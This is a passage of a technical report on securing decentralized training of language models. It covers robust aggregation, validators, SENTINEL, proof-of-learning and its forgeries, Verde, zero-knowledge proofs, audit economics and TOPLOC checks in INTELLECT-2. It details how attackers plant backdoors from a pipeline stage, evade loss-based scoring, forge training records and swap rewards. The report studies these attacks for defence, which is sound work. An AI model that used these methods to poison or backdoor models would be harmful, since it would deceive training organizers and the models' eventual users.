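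5. If the results differ, the validator makes an accusation. Everyone then repeats the calculation and compares it with the published hashes. They ban the accused participant if it cheated and the accuser if it did not.

To combine the parts, participants use a method called CenteredClip instead of a plain average. They look for the value $x$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i}(g_i - x)\,\min\left\{1, \frac{\tau}{\|g_i - x\|}\right\} = 0,$$

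where $g_i$ is what participant $i$ sent and $\tau$ limits how hard any one participant can pull on the result. Suppose that three honest participants send 1, 2 and 3, and an attacker sends 100. The plain average is 26.5. With $\tau = 3$, CenteredClip gives 3, because the differences from 3 are −2, −1, 0 and 97, and reducing the 97 to 3 makes them add up to zero. The attacker has moved the result from 2 to 3 and could not move it further by sending a million.

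The same equation can also be used to catch a participant who combines the parts wrongly. In the example, the four participants would report differences of −2, −1, 0 and 3, which add up to 0. If the participant combining the parts had announced 4 instead, the differences would be −3, −2, −1 and 3, which add up to −3. Real gradients have millions of values, so each participant multiplies its difference by a random direction and reports only the resulting number. An accomplice can report a false number to bring the sum back to 0, but risks a ban if a validator checks its work.

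Some misbehavior, such as refusing to send data to one participant, leaves no proof. The victim can then have both itself and the attacker removed. Attackers gain little by abusing this rule as long as they are in the minority. If 7 of 16 participants are malicious and one of them uses the rule to remove an honest participant, 6 of the remaining 14 are malicious, which is a slightly smaller share.

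Random checks mainly catch repeated attacks. If nine of 16 participants are honest and there is one check per step, an honest validator checks a given attacker in about 4% of steps. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one such check is 98%.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested the protocol on a small image classifier with 16 participants, seven of them malicious and all attacking from step 1,000. The other participants usually banned all seven within 150 steps, and the model recovered its accuracy. One validator was enough against every attack except the one that Baruch and colleagues had designed to look like normal variation, which required two validators, or an eighth of the computing power. In a second test with ALBERT-large, an older and much smaller language model, some attacks raised the loss considerably, but the model recovered in much less time than retraining would have taken. This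 test left out Baruch and colleagues' attack because it was hard to carry out efficiently on separate machines.

Repeating a calculation should expose a backdoor as easily as crude sabotage, because the check does not depend on what a false gradient does to the model. But it cannot expose poisoned text in the public dataset, since an honest validator would compute the same harmful gradient. It also prevents participants from experimenting, which Gauntlet allows.

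### How much one update can count for

Gauntlet instead limits the size of each update and tests its effect on the loss. Templar-1B used only the sign of the combined update, so no attacker could make a weight move further than the learning rate in one step. But one huge update could determine the direction. If 14 participants sent +0.1 for a weight and the fifteenth sent −100, the total would be negative and the weight would move the wrong way.

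To prevent this, the software divided each participant's compressed update $q$ by its length before adding them up:

$$q \leftarrow \frac{q}{\|q\|_2}$$

Lidin and colleagues reported that this greatly reduced the effect of harmful participants and did not slow training in a simulation with only honest participants. They expected honest updates to have similar lengths anyway, because everyone's data came from the same source.

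Covenant-72B did not reduce the combined update to its sign, so the length of the average determined how far the model moved. Its software therefore scaled updates relative to the median length in each round, which one extreme value hardly affects. If five updates have lengths of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 500, their mean length is about 101 but their median is 1.0, so the software would shrink the last update by a factor of 500.

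If 20 participants contribute updates of equal length, each can add at most a twentieth of that length to the average. This rules out model replacement in a single round, because that attack depends on sending a greatly enlarged update. But an attacker can have more than a twentieth of the influence, because honest updates partly cancel out. If the other 19 updates all pointed the same way, the attacker's would be about 5% as long as their sum. If they pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would be only $\sqrt{19} \approx 4.4$ times as long as one update, and the attacker's would be 23% as long as that sum. The true figure is probably in between. The attacker can also push in the same direction again in the next round.

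### What a loss test cannot see

Suppose an attacker trains honestly and adds a backdoor, so that its update is $\Delta_{\text{work}} + \Delta_{\text{backdoor}}$. For a small step $\beta$, its LossScore on a sample of text $D$ is approximately

$$\beta\,\nabla L(D)\cdot\Delta_{\text{work}} + \beta\,\nabla L(D)\cdot\Delta_{\text{backdoor}}.$$

If the backdoor hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary text, the second term is close to zero and the attacker scores about as well as an honest participant. To detect the backdoor, the validator would have to sample a passage containing the trigger by chance. If the trigger appeared in one of every million passages and the validator tested 1,000, the chance would be 0.1%. Even then, that passage would be only one of the 1,000 in the average loss.

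The attacker should also pass the assigned-data test, because it trained on that data. The backdoor takes up part of the permitted length, which leaves less for useful changes and may slightly lower the attacker's rating. Otherwise, the network pays the attacker as it would any other contributor.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet's scores may fail to detect malicious behavior and that a single bad update can do damage before the sender's score falls. Scaling the updates helps limit that damage when the update is unusually large, but the scores may still miss backdoors. Lidin and colleagues also note that participants may send harmful updates by accident while trying to earn more.

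Nobody appears to have tested whether a backdoor planted through Gauntlet would survive heavy compression, being averaged with about 16 other updates, and any later training. The federated learning experiments suggest that it would last longest if the attacker planted it near the end of training.

### Why averaging cannot protect a pipeline

In a data-parallel run, all the updates in a round are attempts to improve the same model, so averaging dilutes a bad one and a validator can compare it with the others. In a pipeline, a worker turns a batch of text into activations that no other worker calculates. The other workers in its stage process different text, so an average of their activations would be meaningless. *Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) calls this a lack of comparable values. Workers in each stage have to trust the activations they receive from the previous stage.

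False activations also cause honest workers to make harmful changes to their own weights, because later stages calculate with those activations and send back wrong gradients. If 10% of the workers in each of 16 stages were malicious and every batch took a random path, only $0.9^{16}$, or 19%, of the batches would avoid all the malicious workers. In a data-parallel run with the same share of attackers, 90% of the updates would be honest.

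Robust averaging can still help when several copies of a stage synchronize their weights. But by then, the honest copies may already have trained on false activations.

Lu and colleagues published the first attack of this kind. A malicious stage reversed the signs of activations or added noise to gradients, and the language models in their tests failed to learn even after many steps. A simple defense is to have a second worker repeat every calculation, which catches all such attacks but halves the training speed.

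### Checking the traffic between stages

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, describe a cheaper defense developed at Pluralis Research. Trusted machines called verifiers sit between the stages and see everything that passes. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of the activations:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\bar{h}_t$$

Here $\bar{h}_t$ is the average of what the stage's workers sent in step $t$. With $\beta = 0.9$, each new step has a weight of 0.1. The verifier keeps a second average for the gradients.

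The verifier then measures how far each worker's values are from the running average, using four measures that include the mean difference and the share of values with the opposite sign. It uses recent distances to determine how much variation is normal. For example, if the median distance is 1.0 and the middle half lie between 0.95 and 1.05, the verifier flags any worker whose distance is more than $1.5 \times 0.10 = 0.15$ from the median. It adjusts the factor of 1.5 during training to keep false alarms rare.

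A worker is excluded after five violations, or after one if its distance exceeds 100 times the threshold. When a verifier flags a worker, it warns the later verifiers so they do not blame honest workers for the same batch. It also sends back the stored average gradient in place of the real one, so training continues and the attacker does not notice.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested this on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 16 stages and 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

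| What the attackers sent | Attackers caught | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros as activations | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Activations with added noise | 92% | 3.89 | 3.83 |
| Ones as gradients | 100% | 10.63 | 3.82 |
| Gradients with noise made to look normal | 79% | 4.18 | 3.94 |
| Gradients with all signs reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
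| Gradients with 1% of the signs flipped | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

SENTINEL stopped every attack that would have ruined the model, usually within about seven steps when the attackers sent false activations. It also caught attackers who knew how the running average worked and tried to stay close to it. The attacks it missed did much less damage. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, attackers who stay below the threshold can push the result away from a good solution only in proportion to that threshold.

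That is reassuring if the attacker wants to stop the run, but less so if the aim is to lower the model's quality unnoticed. A loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means about 19% higher perplexity. Organizers without an undisturbed run for comparison might not realize that anything was wrong.

Results were less consistent in larger tests, for which Dolatabadi and colleagues did little tuning:

- With 256 workers, SENTINEL caught only 26% of the attackers who added noise to their activations.
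- With a 1.2-billion-parameter model, it caught none of them. When attackers sent old activations, it caught them all, but more than 60% of the workers it flagged were honest.
- With a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 workers, it caught 69% of attackers using a mixture of methods. The final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

SENTINEL also assumes that the verifiers, the first and last stages, and more than half of the workers in every other stage are honest, and that everyone is honest during the first 1,000 steps. The organizers can run the verifiers themselves at little cost because verifiers need no GPU. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that each verifier costs 15 cents an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker. In Pluralis-8B, the trainers that carried data between stages would have been a natural place for the checks. Pluralis's later 13-billion-parameter run had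 no central trainers, so the organizers would have to add verifiers or find another way to check.

### A backdoor planted from one middle stage

SENTINEL's tests did not cover backdoors. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed that a participant in a pipeline can plant a backdoor without seeing any of the training text. They split Llama-3.2 1B, a small instruction-tuned model, into four stages and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker held only the second stage. It prepared the backdoor beforehand on its own copy of the public model, then introduced the change gradually during the joint training.

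The finished model answered 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with about 20% for a model trained the same way without an attacker. The loss on the finance data was almost the same for both models, so the usual measure of progress did not reveal the attack.

Ersoy and colleagues then trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but it still answered more than 60% of those that contained the trigger. When the attacker had instead added the whole backdoor at the start, the safety training removed it. Safety training can also make a backdoor harder to find. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, training models to resist attempts to provoke bad behavior sometimes made them better at recognizing their triggers.

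The attacker needs a copy of the model from before the joint training and must know which layers they will hold. The copy is easy to get when a project fine-tunes a public model. In a run that starts from scratch, such as Pluralis-8B, the attacker has no finished model on which to prepare the backdoor, and a participant holding a middle stage sees only that stage. Splitting up the model therefore makes this kind of backdoor harder to plant, and also makes the weights harder to steal.

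The experiment also had only one worker per stage. In Pluralis-8B, several workers held each stage and regularly averaged some of their weights, which would dilute one worker's changes. It is less clear whether SENTINEL would help, because the attacker calculates its activations correctly but with altered weights, so they may look normal on ordinary text. Neither research group tested the attack against SENTINEL.

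### Testing how a contribution behaves

Biswas and colleagues' Chorus defends decentralized fine-tuning by testing how adapters behave. Every participant has the complete model, so they can prompt it with a new adapter applied before accepting that adapter.

The first of its two tests, which checks how readily an adapter copies an example of a refusal, works best early on. The attacker's average score on this test fell from 93% in round 3 to 47% in round 24, probably because the attacker's adapter had learned its trigger so well that examples affected it less.

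The other test becomes more useful as the recipients collect more answers. They look for phrases the adapter keeps producing, and measure how much more likely each phrase becomes when it appears in an example. An adapter that has memorized a phrase already gives it a high probability, so the example makes little difference. For the attacker's refusal, the average log-probability per token rose by 1.07 with the recipients' own adapters but fell by 0.08 with the attacker's. The ratio of the attacker's change to the recipients' is −0.07, and Chorus rejects any adapter with a ratio below 0.1. In the 16-participant runs, every honest adapter had a ratio of at least 0.11, while the attackers' ratios were at most 0.024.

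The two tests missed 10% and 8% of the attacker's adapters when used separately, but none when used together. Biswas and colleagues also tried an attacker that knew about the example test and trained to evade it. By round 15, its scores on that test had fallen below the rejection threshold, but the memorization test still detected it.

These checks made fine-tuning take three to four times as long, and they require most of the participants who receive an adapter to be honest. They would also be difficult to use in the large runs. A participant in a pipeline holds only part of the model, so it cannot query the model. A participant in a data-parallel run could apply an update to its own copy and test it, but a model in early training cannot yet answer questions reliably. And Chorus checks for a model that refuses when it should help, whereas Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor makes a model comply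 when it should refuse.

### What has happened in live runs

The attacks known from live runs are much cruder than those in the experiments. The Christmas attack on Templar, for example, relied on oversized updates. Lidin and colleagues' remark about the effect of scaling implies that other harmful updates reached Templar-1B, but they do not say how many or whether the harm was intended. For Covenant-72B, they mention suspected copying but no poisoning attempts.

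The results for SENTINEL, Chorus, the pipeline backdoor and Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol all come from experiments in which the researchers controlled both the attackers and the honest participants. In the most realistic experiment, which tested SENTINEL on 128 rented machines, simulated attackers disrupted training only when the defense was not used.

Nobody appears to have reported a backdoor in a model from a live run, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the published benchmark scores would not reveal one. Covenant-72B's good scores make severe sabotage unlikely, but they do not rule out a small loss of quality.

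If someone found a backdoor in Covenant-72B, the public intermediate checkpoints would help investigators narrow down when it appeared. They could then apply the updates from those rounds one at a time to see which strengthened it. However, participants stored their updates in their own cloud accounts, so an attacker could have deleted the evidence unless a validator or another participant had kept a copy.

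## Checking that training was computed honestly

Organizers can check whether a participant ran the prescribed training steps on the prescribed data. Gauntlet's loss test does not check this, because it judges an update by its effect on the model and accepts any update that seems to help. However, checking the computation cannot expose poisoned text in the prescribed data.

A second participant could repeat all the work, but that doubles the cost. Most methods therefore repeat only a small part of it.

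### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that whoever trains a model should keep a record that others can spot-check. They wanted to settle disputes over stolen models and to check work done on untrusted machines. The method works as follows:

1. The participant saves the weights every $k$ steps. It also records which examples it used in each step, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
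2. After training, it encrypts the record for the validator, signs it and publishes it. The hashes prevent it from changing the data later.
3. The validator checks where training started. A statistical test shows whether random starting weights fit the claimed distribution. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own record. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim to have started from lucky random weights.
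4. For each pass through the data, the validator picks the $Q$ intervals in which the weights changed most. It loads the weights from the start of each interval, repeats the $k$ steps and compares the results.

The validator accepts an interval if

$$d(W_{t+k}, W'_{t+k}) \leq \delta,$$

where $W_{t+k}$ are the saved weights, $W'_{t+k}$ are the validator's own, and $d$ measures the distance between them. The tolerance $\delta$ is necessary because different hardware rounds differently. Saving checkpoints less often takes less storage, but rounding differences then have more steps in which to grow.

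Jia and colleagues chose the largest changes because honest training moves in small steps, so they expected forged records to contain conspicuous jumps.

### Forged records that pass

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that a forger can avoid large jumps between checkpoints. Suppose a thief steals a model in which one weight is 1.0 and wants to claim that training moved it there from 0. The thief writes down 1,000 checkpoints, each 0.001 higher than the last, and records a learning rate of almost zero. When the validator repeats an interval, the weight hardly moves, so the result differs from the thief's next checkpoint by about 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.008, the validator accepts every interval, although the thief did no training.

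This attack worked on two image classifiers even when the validator checked every interval. Making each false checkpoint took less computation than running one batch of data forward through the model.

The forgery passes because the tolerance is fixed. Rounding differences are small compared with an honest update, but the whole forged update is smaller than the tolerance. Fang and colleagues therefore tried a tolerance proportional to the smaller of the two updates being compared. In the example, the validator's own update is almost zero, so the tolerance is too, and the forgery fails. This stopped every attack known at the time, but they could not prove it would stop all others.

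*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) described an earlier attack that also used closely spaced checkpoints. The attacker alters the training examples, rather than the learning rate, until they produce almost no update. Fang and colleagues found that this worked only with long intervals and a loose tolerance, both of which the validator can change.

Choosing the largest updates creates another weakness. If the validator checks five intervals per pass, a forger can do five intervals of real training at a high learning rate and invent the rest. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the validator always picked the real ones. Random selection avoids this, and *SEDULity* uses it: *SEDULity* (2025) describes a committee whose members each pick stages of training at random. If a fraction $f$ of the intervals is false, $m$ random checks find at least one with a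 probability of about

$$1-(1-f)^m.$$

Checking 20 randomly chosen training intervals gives an 88% chance of catching someone who faked a tenth of them. If they faked only one in 1,000, the chance falls to 2%.

Forgers have less freedom in an open training run, because the organizers can fix the data order and the learning rate. But a participant can still submit weights that differ from the correct ones by up to $\delta$, and can shift them in the same direction every time.

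### Measuring the tolerance, and moving the evidence

A validator can set a tighter tolerance if it knows how much honest results differ. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training on ten types of GPU from Nvidia and AMD and recorded the differences between the gradients. To check an interval of training, their validators repeat it, then compute one gradient from their own final weights and another from the participant's. They take 23 percentiles of the differences between the two gradients, such as the median, and each may be at most three times its value in the honest runs. They use percentiles because a single overall distance could hide a big change to a few weights.

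Even without the factor of three, the limits rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. They caught participants who skipped data, reused old updates or calculated with less precision. An attacker who knew the limits and stayed within them failed to change the model's behavior as intended. The system added 14.3% to the computation and could check intervals of up to 2,000 steps. However, the language model in these tests had only 4 billion parameters, and most tests trained only a small part of it. Su and colleagues also leave out attacks on the optimizer's stored values.

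Those stored values would make replay awkward in a run like Covenant-72B, because the validator has the shared weights but not the other numbers that a participant's update depends on. AdamW keeps two running averages per weight, which normally carry over from one round to the next, and SparseLoCo adds the store of unsent changes. At 16 bits each, these values come to about 436 GB, which would take almost nine hours to upload at 110 megabits per second. Organizers could reset them every round, but this might slow learning.

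In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) avoid the upload by running the checks on the participant's own machine. After every step, a program multiplies the weights by a fixed set of vectors and adds a hash of the result to a signed record. It also repeats a random 1% of the steps. These checks slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. When false data was spread across the run, the program caught nearly all attempts to swap in enough of it to poison a model. A 1% check would usually miss a single false step.

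This design depends on participants not tampering with the checking program, although they control the machine it runs on. Liu and Sharma disguise its code to make tampering difficult. That may be enough for researchers certifying their own results, but strangers who earn money by cheating have more reason to break it. Hardware attestation might protect the program better.

### Two participants and a referee

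Validators don't need a tolerance if honest participants always get exactly the same result. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a Gensyn system in which a client gives the same job to two or more participants. If their results are identical, the client accepts them. If not, a referee with little computing power works out who is wrong.

Suppose that two participants trained for 8,000 steps and ended up with different weights.

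1. Each sends the referee hashes of 20 checkpoints, 400 steps apart. The hashes agree at step 2,400 but not at step 2,800.
2. Both participants repeat these 400 steps and send hashes 20 steps apart. They then do the same for single steps within the interval where the hashes first differ. The referee learns that they first disagree at step 2,537.
3. Each training step is a fixed series of operations, such as matrix multiplications. The participants send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in step 2,537, and the referee finds the first operation where they differ.
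4. If the participants disagree about the operation or its inputs, the referee can settle this from the model's specification and the earlier hashes. If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee runs that one operation.

The participants repeat about 5% of their work, and the referee needs roughly a hundredth of the resources required to run the model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, each participant must store a few hundred gigabytes of checkpoints.

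The referee accepts the correct result as long as at least one participant is honest, even if all the others collude. Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol needs an honest majority. If everyone submits the same false result, however, the referee has no dispute to settle. If attackers run 30% of the machines and the client chooses participants at random, all of them will be attackers 9% of the time with two participants and 2.7% with three. Each additional participant must compute the full run again. Arun and colleagues also warn that participants who rent machines in the same data center might all fail together.

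### Getting identical results from different GPUs

Different GPUs usually do not produce identical results, because they add long lists of numbers in different orders and round after each addition. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 is 100, because 100.4 rounds down both times, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 101, because 100.8 rounds up.

Gensyn's RepOps software makes every GPU add in the same order. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum. The GPU can calculate many entries at once, but it has to add up the terms of each entry one after another. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer this takes than Nvidia's standard software:

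| Task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Training Llama (1 billion) | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Training Llama (1 billion) | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Fine-tuning Llama (8 billion) with an adapter | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

Having two participants train the 1-billion-parameter model on A100s would therefore take about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary run. That multiple would probably be higher for a large run. The comparison used 32-bit arithmetic throughout because RepOps supported nothing else, whereas large runs usually use lower precision to save time and memory. RepOps also worked on only one GPU at a time, while each participant in Covenant-72B used eight. Arun and colleagues expect that fixing the order of operations would work across several GPUs too, but they left this to future work.

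In an alternative by Srivastava and colleagues, participants calculate at higher precision and record how they rounded. This made training GPT-2 only 20% to 40% slower but produced 18 MB of rounding records per step. The method also fails if hardware differences are large enough to affect more than the extra digits.

### Proofs that hide the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a participant show that it calculated correctly without anyone repeating the work or seeing its weights. The participant first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to specific weights without revealing them. It then writes the training step as a huge system of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them.

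Many of these equations are long sums, because matrix products consist of sums. The sumcheck protocol checks each sum in rounds, and each round halves the number of terms left to check. In a round, the validator sends a random number and the participant replies with a short formula. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a participant who started with a false total would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer. For functions that are hard to write as sums and products, the participant proves that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

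A proof is quick to check but slow to make. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the equations use whole numbers of up to 256 bits, which AI chips handle poorly, and must cover every intermediate result. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on an 80 GB chip only because the software works through the layers one at a time.

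The models that training proofs can cover have still grown quickly. *zkDL* (2023) presented what it called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. According to Liu and Sharma, its proofs take less than a second per update for 10 million parameters. Kaizen, from 2024, takes about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier. VeriLoRA covers the largest models in Xia and colleagues' list of training proofs, which have 3 to 13 billion parameters. It needs two to four minutes per step on one A100, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, and a laptop can check the proof in under 8 milliseconds.

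VeriLoRA and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* prove the training of a small adapter while the rest of the model stays fixed. Proving the training of all the weights would take more work. Even if proving took only 1,000 times as long as training for Covenant-72B, a participant would need about two weeks to prove one 20-minute round on the same hardware.

Proofs that a model produced a particular answer are much more advanced than proofs that training was computed honestly. Xia and colleagues list a system that handles 53 tokens per second with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on a single H100. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and has steps that each depend on the state left by the previous one.

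*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the finished model instead. The trainer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves the model's loss on it. Since the weights are already fixed, the trainer can't adapt them to the test. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and this time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. But the proof shows only how well the model does on that text, so it can miss backdoors, as Gauntlet's loss test can.

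| Method | What it shows | Cost | Main assumption | Does the checker need the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning (Jia and colleagues) | Selected intervals lead to nearly the same weights when repeated | Storing checkpoints and repeating intervals | No cheap forgery fits within the tolerance | Yes |
| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | Random intervals stay within measured rounding differences | 14.3% more computation | Most of the checking committee is honest | Yes |
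| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | The recorded steps follow the declared training | Up to 19% more time | Participants cannot tamper with the checking program | Yes, the first and last versions |
| Verde (Arun and colleagues) | The result is exactly correct | At least twice the computation, plus slower arithmetic | At least one participant is honest | The starting weights, and the inputs to one operation in a dispute |
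| Proof of each step (VeriLoRA) | The step is correct for the committed weights and data | About 1,000 times the step, for adapters | The cryptography is secure | No |
| Proof of the final loss (Liang and colleagues) | The finished model reaches a stated loss on chosen text | 131 seconds for 13 billion parameters | The cryptography is secure | No |

Zero-knowledge proofs hide the weights only from the checker. The participant who does the training still needs them.

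### How often to audit

Organizers who can't afford to check everything can audit at random and take a stake from participants who cheat. Suppose that a participant earns a reward $R$ for a job that costs $C$ to do honestly, and that cheating saves $c$. The validator audits with probability $q$. If it finds cheating, it withholds the reward and takes the stake $S$. The expected profits are:

$$\text{Honest: } R - C$$

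$$\text{Cheating: } (1-q)R - qS - (C-c)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives $q(R+S) - c$, so honesty pays if

$$q(R+S) > c.$$

If the reward is 10 and cheating saves 8, the validator has to audit more than 80% of jobs to deter cheating when there is no stake, but only more than 10% when the stake is 70. Expulsion adds to the penalty if the participant loses future earnings, but not if it can rejoin under another name.

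If validators in Covenant-72B had checked 10% of the updates used in each round, they would have repeated about 1.7 of the 17. Two additional servers could do this, although transferring the optimizer's stored values would still be a problem.

Real audits also make mistakes. If an audit recognizes cheating with probability $d$ and wrongly accuses an honest participant with probability $e$, the condition becomes

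$$q(d-e)(R+S) > c.$$

With the same stake of 70, $d = 0.8$ and $e = 0.05$, the validator has to audit at least 13.3% of jobs. False accusations then cost an honest participant $0.133 \times 0.05 \times 80 \approx 0.53$ per job on average. If the work costs 9, that is more than half of the participant's profit of 1. A larger stake would let the validator audit less often, but each false accusation would cost more, so the average loss would stay the same. A more accurate test would reduce that loss.

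### Saboteurs who accept the loss

These calculations assume that participants want to make money. Su and colleagues add a term for someone who gains something else, such as a working backdoor. If this is worth $V$ to the attacker and audits make no mistakes, honesty pays only if

$$q(R+S) > c + (1-q)V.$$

If the backdoor is worth 1,000 and the validator audits 10% of jobs, the stake has to exceed 9,070. With a stake of 70, the validator has to audit more than 93% of jobs. Few honest participants could afford a stake 900 times their reward, and a wealthy attacker might still be willing to lose it.

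Against such an attacker, the timing of the audit matters, because taking the stake does not remove a false update from the model once the outer step has included it. The organizers would have to wait for the audit before each outer step or be ready to return to an earlier checkpoint. Waiting could nearly double the length of a round, because repeating the inner steps takes about as long as doing them the first time.

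If validators audit 10% of updates, an attacker who sends a single false update goes undetected 90% of the time. Validators would have to repeat nearly all the work to catch it reliably.

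## Checking reinforcement learning data from untrusted machines

In INTELLECT-2, participants' machines, called workers, only wrote answers to math and coding problems, while Prime Intellect trained the model on a cluster it trusted. Because the workers sent no gradients, the validators had to check whether the right model had written each answer and whether the answer's score was correct.

### From the weights to the training batch

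A batch of answers in INTELLECT-2 went through the following steps.

1. A worker asked a server which training step still needed answers and downloaded a recent checkpoint.
2. It calculated a seed from its own address, the step number and the number of files it had already submitted. The seed determined which of the 285,000 problems it had to answer.
3. The model wrote the answers. Each step needed 16 answers to each of 256 problems, or 4,096 in total. Every 32 tokens, the worker saved a short fingerprint of the model's last activations, which slowed generation by about 1%.
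4. The worker scored the answers and uploaded a file with the text, the fingerprints and the scores.
5. Validators checked a random sample of the submitted data. If a file failed, they rejected it, and its sender lost its stake and its place in the run.
6. The training cluster read the accepted files. It dropped problems on which all the answers had the same score, because they teach the model nothing, and updated the weights.

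In the experiment with shorter answers, the first file arrived about ten minutes after the workers received the weights. Checking usually took less than a minute, and a full batch was ready after about 22 minutes. Because validators checked only a sample, an occasional bad file could still get through, as with random audits of training.

### Who scores the answers

The workers computed the rewards themselves, according to Prime Intellect's launch announcement for *INTELLECT-2*. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, and either lost 0.0003 for every token by which it missed a target length. A correct answer of 5,000 tokens with a target of 4,000 earned 0.7. Validators checked that the reported rewards were within set limits, but the list of checks in *INTELLECT-2* does not include recomputing them.

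This matters because of how the training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), uses rewards. It compares each answer with the others to the same problem and calculates an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are correct and that length plays no role. The correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If a worker swaps the rewards, the wrong answers get 0.58 and the correct ones −1.73, so the model learns to avoid the correct answers. Every false reward is still 0 or 1, so it would pass a check of the limits.

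In INTELLECT-2, validators could easily have recomputed most rewards, because about 91% of the problems were in mathematics, where a program only has to compare the final answer with the known one. For coding problems, validators would have had to run strangers' code on their own machines. The workers ran this code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer.

### Why reading is cheaper than writing

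A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to run 2,000 times to produce a 2,000-token answer. Each time, the chip fetches all the weights from memory, and most of its computing power sits idle while it waits. A validator already has the finished text, so it can run all 2,000 tokens through the model in a single pass and fetch the weights only once.

Checking text takes less computation than generating it, but estimates of the difference vary. *INTELLECT-2* gives a speedup of up to 100 times. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes a later run in which checking took about 25 times less computation than generating. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions three to five times as many tokens per second. The difference is smaller if a worker writes many answers at once, because the chip can use the weights for all of them each time it fetches them.

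### A fingerprint of 258 bytes

While reading the text, the validator recomputes the model's activations and compares them with the worker's. Sending all the worker's activations would take too much space. For Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer produces 4,096 numbers per token, or 262 KB for every 32 tokens. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 258 bytes.

A TOPLOC worker takes the 128 largest activations once every 32 tokens. Large values are more reliable because rounding mostly disturbs small ones, some of which are left over when two large numbers nearly cancel. Computers store a number such as 6.5 as $1.625 \times 2^2$, with an exponent of 2 and a mantissa of 1.625. When Ong and colleagues generated texts and then recomputed the activations, the exponents matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values and 91.5% of all 4,096.

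The worker then packs the positions and values into a polynomial. Suppose it has two activations, 3 at position 1 and 5 at position 2. The line $y = 2x + 1$ passes through both points, so the worker sends only the coefficients 2 and 1. A validator that finds its largest activations at the same positions puts 1 and 2 into the formula and gets 3 and 5. If it finds one at position 4 instead, the formula gives 9, which probably won't match the activation there. The software calculates with whole numbers to avoid new rounding errors. For 128 activations, the polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each, and two more bytes hold a number used to shorten the positions. The total is 258 bytes, compared with 768 for listing each position and value separately.

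The validator rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents match, it also compares the mantissas, which can take 128 values at 16-bit precision. It rejects the fingerprint if the mantissas differ by more than 10 steps on average, or if the median difference is more than 8 steps.

### Tests of TOPLOC

Ong and colleagues tested whether TOPLOC accepts honest work from different hardware and rejects work from a changed model or prompt.

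| What was different | Exponent mismatches out of 128 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPU type or number of GPUs | At most 20 | Accepted |
| Software for the attention layers | At most 28 | Accepted |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 | Rejected |
| Hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | At least 74 | Rejected |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 | Rejected |
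| Another model | At least 125 | Rejected |

TOPLOC also detected when a worker calculated at 16 bits instead of 32, because the mantissas differed far too much. Overall, it detected every change and never rejected honest work. But Ong and colleagues set the limits after examining these results, so the perfect score doesn't test them independently. The wide gap between 28 and 67 mismatches is better evidence that TOPLOC can detect changes of this kind.

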